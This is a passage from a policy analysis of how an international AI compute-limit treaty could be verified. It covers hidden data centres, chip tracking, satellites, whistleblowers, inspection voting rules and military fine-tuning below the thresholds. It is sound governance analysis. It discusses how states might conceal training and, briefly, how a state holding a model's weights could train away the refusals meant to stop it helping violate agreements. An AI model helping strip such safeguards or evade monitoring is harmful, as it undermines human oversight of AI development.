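A defence ministry that wanted to exceed the training limit would put the chips somewhere the agency doesn't know about, because declared sites have meters and cameras. The treaty would cover the hidden site whatever its purpose, but nobody could enforce it there, and it would restrain only the states that had declared everything. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones.

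A state's own project is also harder to find than a company's. The MIRI draft leaves most of the search for smaller clusters to domestic authorities, who can read sales records, send the police and order owners to report. If the owner is the state, those authorities may be helping to hide the chips. The evidence then has to come from sources the government doesn't control.

### Sales and production records

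Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on finding secret data centres. A data centre can be almost anywhere, and several small ones may be able to train a model together. If the agency tracks every new chip, it has to search only for those made before the agreement.

Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that it has identified the facilities housing only about 15 percent of the 20.2 million. The share is low partly because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also records who owns chips but not who rents them.

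Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million too, leaving on the order of a million, which is a rough ceiling on the largest hidden cluster. A ministry would need far fewer. One percent of 4.5 million is 45,000. If these are H100-equivalents running at the speed the MIRI draft assumes, they reach the strict threshold in

T = 10^24 / (45,000 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 22,500 seconds,

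or about 6 hours. They reach 10^26 FLOP in about 26 days.

In April 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate of the chips held by "Other" owners by about 1 million H100-equivalents, which it described as around 5 percent of the total, because it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from that group. The error was more than 20 times the size of the 45,000-chip cluster in the example, so an inspector can't expect such estimates to reveal that many missing chips. The agency would need the sellers' own records, with serial numbers.

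Smuggled chips are missing even from those records or appear under the wrong buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. Customs data can narrow the search. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. A mismatch like this points investigators to a trade route but not to a specific facility, and the buyers may well be ordinary companies.

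### Satellites and electricity

Satellites can find a data centre above roughly 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by its cooling equipment. A site of that size fits in about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt figure from one open study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

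| Hidden site (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | What an outsider might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Power lines, a substation and large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Cooling towers on a small building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

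The table shows why Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden capacity fails first as thresholds fall. Inspectors can still watch every chip at a declared site, however few a violation needs, but a smaller hidden site is harder to notice. A site just small enough to escape detection by satellite would need about three years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and in Aguirre's plan, but little more than a day to reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. Satellites could therefore help greatly in enforcing the higher limit against a secret project, while enforcing the lower one depends on records and informants.

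Electricity records have the same weakness for small sites. A site of 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Larger sites can be mistaken for cryptocurrency mines or for some factories, which also draw steady power day and night. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to aluminium smelters to check that nobody has converted them into data centres. In a secret state project, the government may also control the utility that keeps the records, whereas other states can use satellites without its cooperation.

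Satellite images can also help check what a state or company says about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared public announcements with images of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis. The two did not always match, and the study warns against relying on official timetables and permits alone.

All these size limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the building. If a state deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. Currents would usually disperse the heat before a satellite could detect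 it. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the electrical transformers from 5 to 20 kilometres away, but they would generally have to be inside the host's territorial waters.

Building and maintaining such a site would be much harder to hide. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cable it needs, and the equipment used for large training runs needs frequent repairs. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, there were 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues therefore expect a state that wants to cheat to choose a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can reach the equipment. A data centre disguised as a factory also needs no unusual ships, and its deliveries look like any other factory's.

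### What intelligence services may do

Article X of the MIRI draft relies heavily on the parties' own intelligence work. Each party uses its national technical means, which include satellites, signals collection and other remote sensing. Each also promises not to interfere with other parties' means or impede them through deliberate concealment. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START similarly protected such monitoring.

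Two of these promises need tighter wording for military sites. Armies put computers underground to protect them from bombs, so a ministry could deny that it did so for concealment. The text could require states to declare any new underground site with a power supply above a few megawatts, whatever its purpose. The draft also counts "cyber" among national technical means, so on a literal reading, a ministry that blocks foreign hackers could be interfering with verification. The draft protects only methods consistent with international law, but states disagree about whether international law allows hacking a defence network. The promise not to interfere should cover only satellites and other sensors that operate from outside the country.

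Intelligence can locate an undeclared site, but the state may still refuse to let inspectors in. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, where the IAEA asked for a special inspection after member states supplied intelligence about undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced it would leave the NPT.

Other governments also can't easily check secret evidence. The United States might be certain that China has an undeclared site but be unwilling to reveal the intercepted call that led to it. Under Article X, the agency gives the United States and China everything it receives, but the draft doesn't oblige either country to share all its own findings. Smaller members would have to trust one of the two powers or buy their own satellite images.

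### Interviews and whistleblowers

A hidden data centre needs electricians, cooling engineers, suppliers and AI researchers, and any of them may talk. Article IX allows American and Chinese officials to interview researchers and monitor where they work. A sudden change in a specialist's career can be a clue even if they say nothing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because leading physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

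Interviews are less promising when a state is hiding its own project. The researcher's government may supervise the conversation, which protects the researcher from abuse but makes a confession unlikely. There is also no dependable way to detect lies. Scher points out that the CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. An interviewer might still learn something by asking several technicians the same routine questions, such as who delivered the chillers, and comparing their answers.

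Whistleblowers can reveal sites too small for satellites to find. Article X protects employees, contractors, officials and suppliers who report in good faith, along with their relatives and close associates. States must not dismiss, prosecute or imprison them, and secrecy agreements that forbid such reports are void. Other parties must offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, provide travel documents and arrange safe transit. IAEA safeguards don't include such protections.

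Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as very useful for international checks on clusters of every size, down to 16 H100-equivalents. Baker and colleagues are more cautious and say that the effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. Suppose 200 people know about a site, and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

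1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63.

With 20 people it is about 10 percent. A ministry would also choose loyal staff and tell most of them very little, so whistleblowers, too, are less likely to expose a small site than a large one.

Asylum helps only people who can leave their country. A government that holds an engineer's passport can ignore travel documents from another state, and the engineer's parents may have to stay behind. Two American laws are still useful precedents. A 1949 law lets the CIA bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law offered visas to up to 750 former Soviet scientists. Money might also persuade some people to come forward. Scher's model is an American programme for reporting securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. The MIRI draft does not include payments,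 and Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see them as bribing citizens to betray their country.

The draft could also expose the whistleblowers it means to protect. Article X requires the agency to keep their identities secret, but also to pass "all information it receives" to the United States and China without withholding anything. If a Chinese technician reported a Chinese army site, the agency would have to send the report to Beijing. Even without a name, the details might show who wrote it. The text should let the agency withhold the source and the report from the suspected state until inspectors arrive at the site. It should also protect people who are honestly mistaken, because a technician who sees racks of servers behind a guarded door can't always tell whether they contain AI chips.

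### Who can block a challenge inspection

Satellite images or a technician's report may justify a search, but someone still has to enter the building. The MIRI draft's procedure for a challenge inspection runs as follows:

1. A party asks for an inspection, or the agency's own analysis suggests one.
2. The Executive Council considers the evidence. It can ask for more, propose an inspection or drop the matter.
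3. The Council approves the inspection by consensus.
4. The state where the site is located grants access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave.
5. Inspectors whom both the requesting and the inspected party have accepted enter the site. They report only what bears on the agreement.

Inspectors can carry out at most 20 such inspections a year in one party's territory, unless the Council agrees by consensus to change the number. Whether 20 is enough depends on the quality of the leads. If each lead has a one-in-ten chance of being right, 20 inspections have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one hidden site. If inspectors instead chose 20 buildings at random from 1,000 candidates that included one hidden site, their chance of finding it would be 2 percent.

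The 24 hours before inspectors arrive are short by the standards of arms control, but the 45,000 chips in the earlier example could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in that time. Their owner probably could not remove some 5,600 eight-chip servers before the inspection, however, and an undeclared cluster of that size is a violation whatever it has been computing. A container with 100 chips is harder to catch because it could leave on one lorry before the inspectors arrived.

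Consensus is the more serious problem, because nothing in the draft stops the Council's two initial members, the United States and China, from voting on their own cases. If China asked to inspect an American air base, the United States could block the request, and China could do the same for its own sites. Either could also block an inspection of an ally. A suspected member would learn of the request before the 24 hours began. Every other party would have to admit inspectors whenever the two agreed, so the states most able to train a frontier model in secret would have the best protection against a search. The two might also tacitly agree to leave each other's bases alone.

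A state's refusal to allow an inspection would be only weak evidence that it is hiding a data centre. Suppose one in 20 suspicious military sites is a hidden data centre. If states always refuse inspections of those sites, and refuse half the time at the other suspicious sites to protect other secrets, a refusal raises the probability of a hidden data centre from 5 percent to only about 10 percent.

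Independent intelligence partly makes up for this. The United States and China would probably notice each other's largest secret sites without any vote, and the fear of defectors might deter some smaller ones. But neither intelligence nor the fear of defectors gives a third state proof it can check or settles a false accusation. An innocent ministry therefore also has a reason to want a workable inspection procedure, since letting inspectors in may be the only way to end the suspicion.

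### Voting rules that remove the block

The treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests both avoid giving the suspected state a veto. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty. Neither the state that requested the inspection nor the suspected state takes part in the vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), an inspection needs the approval of at least 30 of the council's 51 members.

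| Rule | Can a state block an inspection of its own site? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus, as in the MIRI draft | Yes, if it sits on the Council | The two leading powers are exempt in practice |
| Consensus without the suspected state | No, but a Council member can protect an ally | With two members, one of them decides alone |
| Majority in favour, as in the CTBT | Not alone, once the Council is large | The requesting state has to win votes and reveal evidence |
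| Majority needed to stop it, as for chemical weapons | No | States may make requests to harass a rival |
| Fixed quota without a vote | No | A state can use up its quota on poor leads |

Simply replacing consensus with a majority would change nothing at first, because a majority of two is still both. The chemical weapons rule would leave no one to vote when one member challenged the other, so every request would go ahead. A quota would then be the only protection against harassment. A drafter could write:

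> A challenge inspection begins 12 hours after a Party requests it, unless three quarters of the Council members entitled to vote decide that the request is frivolous or abusive. Neither the requesting Party nor the Party to be inspected may vote, and no vote takes place until the Council has nine members. No Party may request more than ten of the 20 inspections permitted each year in another Party's territory. A Party may object to an inspector when the agency proposes the name for the standing list, but not after a request for an inspection.

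The third paragraph also prevents a state from blocking a search by repeatedly rejecting inspectors. Under the MIRI draft, a state might do this until it had emptied the building. The host could still cover equipment unrelated to AI if it offered another way to show that no undeclared chips were present.

This version may be too much for either power to accept, and states may not use even a better voting rule. Scher notes that no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, although the inspected state has no right to refuse. Governments may fear exposing a source or provoking a request in return. A vote also can't force a state to let inspectors in. But the new rule would make refusing an inspection a breach rather than a lawful vote, which matters when other states decide how to respond.

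If the United States and China insist on keeping the right to block inspections, the treaty should at least attach a condition to its use. A state that blocks an inspection could be required to allow a measurement of the site's power supply within 24 hours. This would reveal a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents at a base that was supposed to hold only warehouses, but not a container holding 100.

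### What an unsuccessful search proves

How reassuring an empty-handed search is depends on its chance of finding a site if there had been one. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a hidden site of a certain size exists, and d the chance that the search would have found it. The probability after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

Suppose p, the probability before the search that a state has an undeclared site of a given size, is 20 percent. If the search finds nothing, the probability falls to about 2 percent for a very large site that the search would find nine times out of ten, but only to 18 percent for a small one that it would find one time in ten. The agency should therefore state its results by size. For example, it might report that it is confident there is no undeclared site above 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that it can't judge below 1,000. If inspectors find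 no chips in a building, that shows only that the chips were not there that day.

Treating every failed search as proof of clever hiding would be just as wrong. In early 2003 United Nations inspectors in Iraq found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and the American government argued that Iraq was deceiving them. After the invasion, American teams searched the country for well over a year and found no such stockpiles either. A state that keeps asking for inspections of the same base should have to bring new evidence each time.

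## Military adaptation of models below the thresholds

An army can secretly adapt a model that a company trained lawfully and declared, and use it to choose targets, read intercepted messages or break into computer networks, all without a hidden data centre. The MIRI draft would not require most of this work to be reported, because adapting a model usually takes a tiny fraction of the compute used to train it.

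### What an adaptation costs

The formula for training compute also works for post-training, with D as the number of tokens in the new material. Suppose an intelligence service fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, which is about as much text as 750 books. The compute is

C = 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP.

The monitored threshold of 10^22 FLOP is some 240 times the compute this adaptation needs. Scher and colleagues would separately prohibit post-training above 10^23 FLOP, about 2,400 times what it needs, and *Article IV* of If Anyone Builds It sets the same limit. The service could do the work on the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft lets anyone keep undeclared, in about 45 minutes at the speed the draft assumes.

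A common method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes even less compute. It adds small sets of new parameters to the model's layers and trains only those, as Cheung (2024) explains in *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*. Training still uses the original parameters to make predictions and to pass the error back through the model, but it doesn't compute corrections for them. This removes about a third of the operations and brings the example down to 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP. It reduces memory use by even more, so the work fits on fewer chips.

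Other ways of adapting a model use no training compute. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. A user can also write detailed instructions, or connect the model to software such as a map database or a program that scans code for flaws. These methods do not change the model's parameters, so they are not training runs under the MIRI draft. If the same 70-billion-parameter model processed a billion tokens of intercepts, it would use about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, more than three times the compute of the fine-tuning. Those operations would not count towards a limit.

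*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) examines what armed forces could build with Microsoft's ordinary commercial cloud services. It concludes that language models' ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many military applications.

The speed at which the Pentagon replaced Anthropic's models also suggests that much of a military AI system's usefulness comes from the data and software around the model, which a limit on training compute doesn't cover. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in early 2026 and began replacing its models. By September, about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Maven, the Palantir system that American forces use for intelligence and targeting, had switched months earlier.

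### Military models made from public ones

The best-known Chinese example is ChatBIT, described in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024). The team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA-13B, a public model with 13 billion parameters, on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online. Some team members worked at the Academy of Military Science, the research body of the Chinese armed forces. The Japan Times (2024) instead identified the base model as Llama 2 13B, a later version of the same size.

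If each record contained 500 tokens and the model was trained on each one once, the adaptation took about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/2,600 of the monitored threshold. According to Cheung, Meta had trained the base model on a trillion tokens, which would have taken 7.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Under the MIRI draft, the original training would have needed approval, but the military adaptation would not have had to be reported.

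ChatBIT modestly outperformed Vicuna-13B, another model based on LLaMA, by 1.6 to 3.2 points on four scores that measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. These scores are weak evidence of whether an intelligence officer would make better decisions with it. Cheung also describes more ambitious work, in which researchers at the Chinese aircraft maker AVIC used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a smaller learning system made the quick adjustments. In simulation, this raised the jamming system's reward score by about 25 to 31 percent.

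An American example gives stronger evidence that adaptation with little compute can make up for a model's smaller size. *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b, a public OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. EdgeRunner's developers compared the fine-tuned model with GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, on four sets of military questions they had written themselves. It matched or beat GPT-5 on all four, except at one setting on the combat medic test and one on the general military knowledge test. Assuming 1,000 tokens a record, one pass through the data would take at most 2 × 10^20 FLOP, about one-fiftieth of the monitored threshold.

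A compute limit assumes that bigger training runs produce more capable models, but in a narrow field a small model with the right data can catch up with a much larger one. The test results for *EdgeRunner 20B* are limited evidence of this, because its developers had an interest in a good result and answering questions about doctrine or cyber operations is easier than conducting an operation. The model also runs on equipment with no network connection, where no outside monitor would notice it.

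Other armed forces can also adapt existing models. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at two Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems adapted a model with further pre-training, fine-tuning and training on preferred answers. They used text from publicly available American military doctrine, government documents and news. Under the MIRI draft, all three stages would count as post-training, although developers often call the first "continual pretraining". Recorded Future (2025) judged that China's armed forces and defence industry were probably prioritising models fine-tuned for intelligence tasks.

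### Training on classified data

In May, Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that handle secret data and for a more restricted level above them. About 3 million military and civilian staff were also getting special versions of ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Vincent calls such versions "military-tuned", which could mean that the companies retrained them or only changed their instructions and settings. Of these changes, only retraining would count towards a compute limit.

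The Pentagon has also discussed letting companies train models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a March 2026 report by MIT Technology Review. A copy of a commercial model would be trained in an accredited data centre on data that the Pentagon continued to own. The company's staff would see the data only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials wanted to test the method first on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. At the time of the report, models in classified systems read secret documents to answer questions but were not trained on them.

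Models have been put to serious military use even without training on classified data. According to The Decoder, models in classified settings helped to analyse targets in Iran. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* says that the United States also reportedly used Anthropic's Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A treaty that restricted only training on classified data would therefore not have affected these operations.

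Training on secret data makes the finished model harder to inspect, though it doesn't change the number of operations. OODA Loop's *The Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the warning that such training carries "unique security risks", because the intelligence ends up in the model. Someone who can question the model may be able to make it repeat what it learned. If the model instead retrieves secrets from a separate database, a ministry can disconnect the database before a foreign inspector runs a test. The ministry can't easily remove secrets from a model trained on them, so it has a much better reason to refuse the test.

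### When an adaptation would reach a threshold

The table shows how much text a 70-billion-parameter model can be trained on at different levels of post-training compute, and how long the training would take on 16 H100s at the speed the MIRI draft assumes.

| Post-training compute (FLOP) | Tokens | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (prohibited above this) | 240 billion | 73 days |
| 10^22 (reported above this) | 24 billion | 7.3 days |
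| 10^21 | 2.4 billion | 18 hours |
| 10^20 | 240 million | 1.8 hours |
| 10^19 | 24 million | 11 minutes |

Few military document collections contain 24 billion tokens, but intelligence services also hold large amounts of other data. If a satellite image counts as 1,000 tokens, 24 million images would reach the monitored threshold. A larger model would reach it with fewer tokens. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token would need 1.7 billion, which is still about 17 times as many as in the 100-million-token adaptation.

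Reinforcement learning is the most likely way for a military project to cross the line, because the model produces its own training material and there is no natural end to it. Suppose an army trains the 70-billion-parameter model to break into simulated networks, and each attempt runs to 10,000 tokens. Generation and learning together take about eight operations per parameter for each token, so one attempt costs

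8 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^4 = 5.6 × 10^15 FLOP.

The project would reach the monitored threshold after about 1.8 million attempts and the post-training limit after about 18 million. If the army made 100 attempts at each of 20,000 exercises, the total would be 2 million, so it would have to report the run and get it approved. With a model a tenth of the size, it could make ten times as many attempts before reaching that threshold.

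Leading developers already train at this scale. DeepSeek made its R1 model from DeepSeek-V3 largely by reinforcement learning. The training compute estimates for the two models are rounded, but they differ by about 10^24 FLOP, which suggests that turning V3 into R1 took several times the post-training limit. A defence ministry that wanted to greatly improve an older model this way would have to break the treaty.

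An unreported run that crosses a threshold is a violation, but it may go unnoticed. An army with 16 undeclared chips could reach the post-training limit in ten weeks without using a site that inspectors monitor. Doing so in a day would take more than 1,000 chips, which would have to be at a declared site, where inspectors can at least tell that someone is training a model.

The draft also applies its limits to each post-training run separately, so a laboratory could adapt one model in many runs, each below 10^22 FLOP, without ever having to report them. The illustrative scope clause prevents this by counting all training of a model towards a single total, but this is too strict for post-training. Any model that took more than 10^22 FLOP to train would need approval for even the smallest later change, and nobody could change a model from before the treaty that was already above 10^24 FLOP.

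A separate total for post-training compute would work better. It would start at zero when the treaty took effect or when the original model was finished, whichever came later, and include every change that led to a given version. If a laboratory combined several adapted versions into one, the new version's total would be the sum of theirs. The intelligence service in the example could then make about 240 such changes to one model before it had to report.

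### Whether this is a defect

The compute rule is meant to prevent superintelligence, and by that standard it is working as intended. Scher and colleagues set the post-training limit to stop large modifications of existing models, not small ones. Training a model to sort intercepted calls by dialect brings it no closer to superintelligence.

On this view, other law governs how armies use ordinary AI. The law of armed conflict already requires commanders to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever software proposed the target. Governments can also agree to restrict particular uses. Scher and colleagues mention a 2024 understanding between the United States and China that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. In their hypothetical sequence of steps towards a full agreement, the two countries first issue a joint declaration, promising to avoid certain uses of AI and not to be the first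 to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. These promises come before the compute limits and don't depend on them.

This defence is weaker where an adaptation improves general abilities. Training a model to break into networks also teaches it to plan, recover from mistakes and work for long periods without help, some of the abilities a treaty against superintelligence is meant to hold back. Scher and colleagues concede that a much more effective fine-tuning method would be a major risk to their agreement and might come with little warning.

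The political objection is that states sign a treaty to feel safer, and secret military gains could undo that even if they are all lawful. Suppose China sees American cyber operations improve sharply within a month. The cause might be a prohibited training run, a few days of permitted fine-tuning or a better search program. China can't tell which from the attacks, and the United States can't prove it complied without revealing its methods. Officials who already suspect cheating would probably assume the worst.

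The rule also favours states that have large models when it takes effect. If an American company has already trained a model with 10^26 FLOP, the US government may keep adapting it for military use. A state that starts later may train new models only up to 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of that. Public models narrow the gap, as the work on LLaMA and gpt-oss-20b shows, but only as far as companies choose to release their best ones. The state that started later could object much as India did to the nuclear test ban.

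Both complaints show that governments shouldn't present the treaty as a limit on military AI in general. They don't show that the compute limit is in the wrong place, since lowering it wouldn't take away a model that already exists. Drafters could add a sentence saying that the limits do not govern the use or smaller adaptation of permitted models, and that other agreements may. Some states would dislike such an explicit statement, but it would make it harder to treat every improvement in a rival's weapons as evidence of a breach.

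### Repairs that leave purpose out

Negotiators who want more than this have several options. The table compares them using the 45-minute adaptation as a test case.

| Repair | Would it reveal the adaptation? | Does it depend on purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Lower post-training limits | Only below about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and only on monitored chips | No |
| Custody of model weights | Only for models that nobody has released or leaked | No |
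| Declarations of end use | Only if the state is truthful | Yes |
| Monitoring of inference | Perhaps, at declared sites | Yes, if inspectors judge what users ask |
| Tests under Article XIII | No, but they can show what it might achieve | Not unless they look for military skills |

Lowering the post-training limit is the simplest change to draft but among the hardest to enforce. To cover the example, the limit would have to be around 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 reaches in under three hours. Hospitals, universities and hobbyists would have to report, and ChatBIT would still have been below the limit. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that enforcement becomes more expensive as a threshold falls, because more people can break the rule. An army could also do the work on chips that the treaty doesn't require it to declare, so the burden would fall mostly on civilians.

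A smaller reduction in the threshold might be worthwhile. Requiring reports above 10^21 FLOP would cover reinforcement learning with about 180,000 attempts in the network example, while exempting most ordinary fine-tuning. But 16 H100s can perform 10^21 FLOP in 18 hours, so the agency would learn more from honest reports than from any violations it caught.

Controlling who holds a model's weights regulates the model rather than its training. Weights are most of a model's parameters, though the term often refers to the whole file. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to stop weights from leaving a data centre, and close monitoring of that site. The agency could keep a hash of every approved model, and inspectors could check the running version against it. A mismatch would show that someone had changed the model, but not why. The check would also have to cover any parameters stored separately,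 because fine-tuning with LoRA can leave the original file unchanged.

Custody has two large weaknesses. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up about 140 gigabytes, small enough to copy onto a portable drive, and a single leak permanently ends control over it. Custody also doesn't cover models that are already public. A ministry that couldn't take a controlled model to an unmonitored site could start from a public one instead, and might lose little performance in a narrow field.

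Under custody, the model can't leave the building where it is held, so a military ship that lost its link to the data centre would lose the model too. A ministry would also refuse to give a foreign custodian a copy of a model trained on secret reports. That model would have to stay at the ministry's own site under a joint seal, with a log of every copy. Even then, custody makes sense only for the few models that are well ahead of anything public.

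### Repairs that bring purpose back

In a declaration of end use, a ministry might promise to use a model for logistics and translation but not for choosing targets. This addresses the worry about secret military use most directly, but it requires inspectors to determine what a model is used for, which purpose-blind jurisdiction was supposed to make unnecessary.

Two companies have tried to restrict military use of their models, with little success so far. Cheung notes that Meta's licence for Llama expressly prohibited military use, but the researchers who made ChatBIT used the model anyway. Anthropic had more leverage because its models were already in the Pentagon's classified systems. It wanted contract terms barring the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on use for "all lawful purposes", according to Vincent,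 then labelled the company a supply chain risk and moved to its competitors. The two sides were still in court in September 2026.

Under a treaty, unlike a contract, a rival would accept the same restriction, so a government would get something in return. But a government that wouldn't accept two narrow limits from its own supplier is unlikely to give foreign inspectors a full list of uses. A short list of forbidden uses in a separate agreement is more realistic. Cheating would still be hard to detect, but a leaked document could later prove that a state had broken the agreement, and officials who knew of a forbidden use would have a specific violation to report.

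Monitoring inference would show more, because it covers what the model does after adaptation. Some companies already screen users' requests, for example to find people trying to make biological weapons. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how complete such screening is. They consider it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors would have to know about every running copy.

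Undeclared chips make it nearly impossible to monitor how militaries use these models. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes for training, 16 H100s could process almost 10 billion tokens a day with a 70-billion-parameter model. Real systems generate text much less efficiently, but even a hundredth of that would be enough for a busy intelligence staff. At declared sites, monitoring is difficult because a targeting officer's questions reveal the operation. An automated filter could keep the text from inspectors and report only a category, but both armies would still have to agree on a definition of "targeting".

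Monitoring can be narrower than this. Inspectors might check only which version of a model is running and on how many chips, without judging its use. Or the filter might flag only work on building more capable AI. This would require examining what the model is doing, but it stays close to the treaty's aim and would leave an army's other secrets alone. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to contribute much to such work. Negotiators would have to repeat that assessment for the models of late 2026 before deciding that training limits alone were enough.

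Scher and Thiergart also discuss building models that refuse to help violate international agreements. They thought this was probably feasible for 2024 systems after a few years of research. A state that holds the weights could try to train the refusals away, so this measure works best together with custody.

### What the agency's own tests can add

The agency's tests under Article XIII cover only models from declared training or post-training. Other governments may learn which tests took place and see a summary, but they cannot access the model unless its owner agrees. The Director-General may release more detail if that seems necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction.

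A ministry that secretly uses 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP to adapt an approved model has no duty to declare the new version, so the agency would keep testing the old one. Ordinary tests might miss the change even if the ministry submitted the adapted model. *EdgeRunner 20B* did about as well as its parent model on almost all the general tests its developers ran, and differed mainly on military questions.

Article XIII would be more useful if the agency tested how capable a declared model can become after adaptation. Its staff would give the approved version a few standard adaptations on public data, connect it to common software tools and then measure its abilities. Each adaptation on the scale of the example would occupy 16 H100s for less than an hour. Scher and colleagues already want the agency to watch for better ways of getting results from old models, such as new prompting methods, and these tests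 would extend that monitoring to small amounts of training.

If a model became dangerous after such treatment, the agency could refuse to approve similar models or propose a lower limit. It would not need to know whether an army, a company or a hospital wanted the model, so the rule would still apply regardless of purpose. Purpose would matter only if the agency chose tests specifically to detect military skills. The notes to Article XIII come close to this by suggesting checks of the training data for specifically dangerous tasks, although their example is automating AI research.

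These tests would require agency staff to create the versions that people fear, so they would have to work in a secure facility and destroy the results. Staff also couldn't reproduce what a ministry might achieve with decades of classified data, so the measured ability would be only the minimum a ministry could reach. The agency should therefore leave a margin when it sets the limits, and a model that came close to a dangerous level after an hour's adaptation on public text would be too capable to approve.

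## How to answer states that refuse to open military programmes

Under a limit on training compute, foreign officials would monitor computers that a defence ministry considers vital, even if those officials ignored small adaptations of lawful models. The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, gives governments several reasons to accept this monitoring. The United States and China would hold vetoes. Only members could own large sets of AI chips, and a state that left would have to give them up. As a last resort, members could use force against anyone who tried to build superintelligence. These reasons are least convincing to nuclear-armed states, which are also the hardest to compel.

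### Secrets unrelated to AI

A ministry with nothing to hide about AI may still refuse inspection. Its large computers may simulate warheads, break codes or plan operations, and rivals would like to learn about this work. Scher and colleagues accept that armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all. Their Article VII therefore allows more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive sites.

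This protects the data on the machines better than the information the agency collects about them. Under Article X, the agency passes everything it receives to the United States and China. If France declared a nuclear-weapons computer, both countries would receive the details, but France would have no right to see details of theirs. Even a power reading can be sensitive, since a code-breaking centre that runs at full load for three nights may be preparing for a crisis.

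Intelligence services already use a rule called originator control, under which whoever receives a secret may not pass it on without the permission of the service that supplied it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the agency borrow such practices for its reports on researchers. A drafter could extend the rule to monitoring data from sensitive sites. The agency would then tell other members only whether a site had complied, sending alarms at once and routine results monthly. The United States and China would lose some of the raw data for their independent checks, so they would have to trust the agency more.

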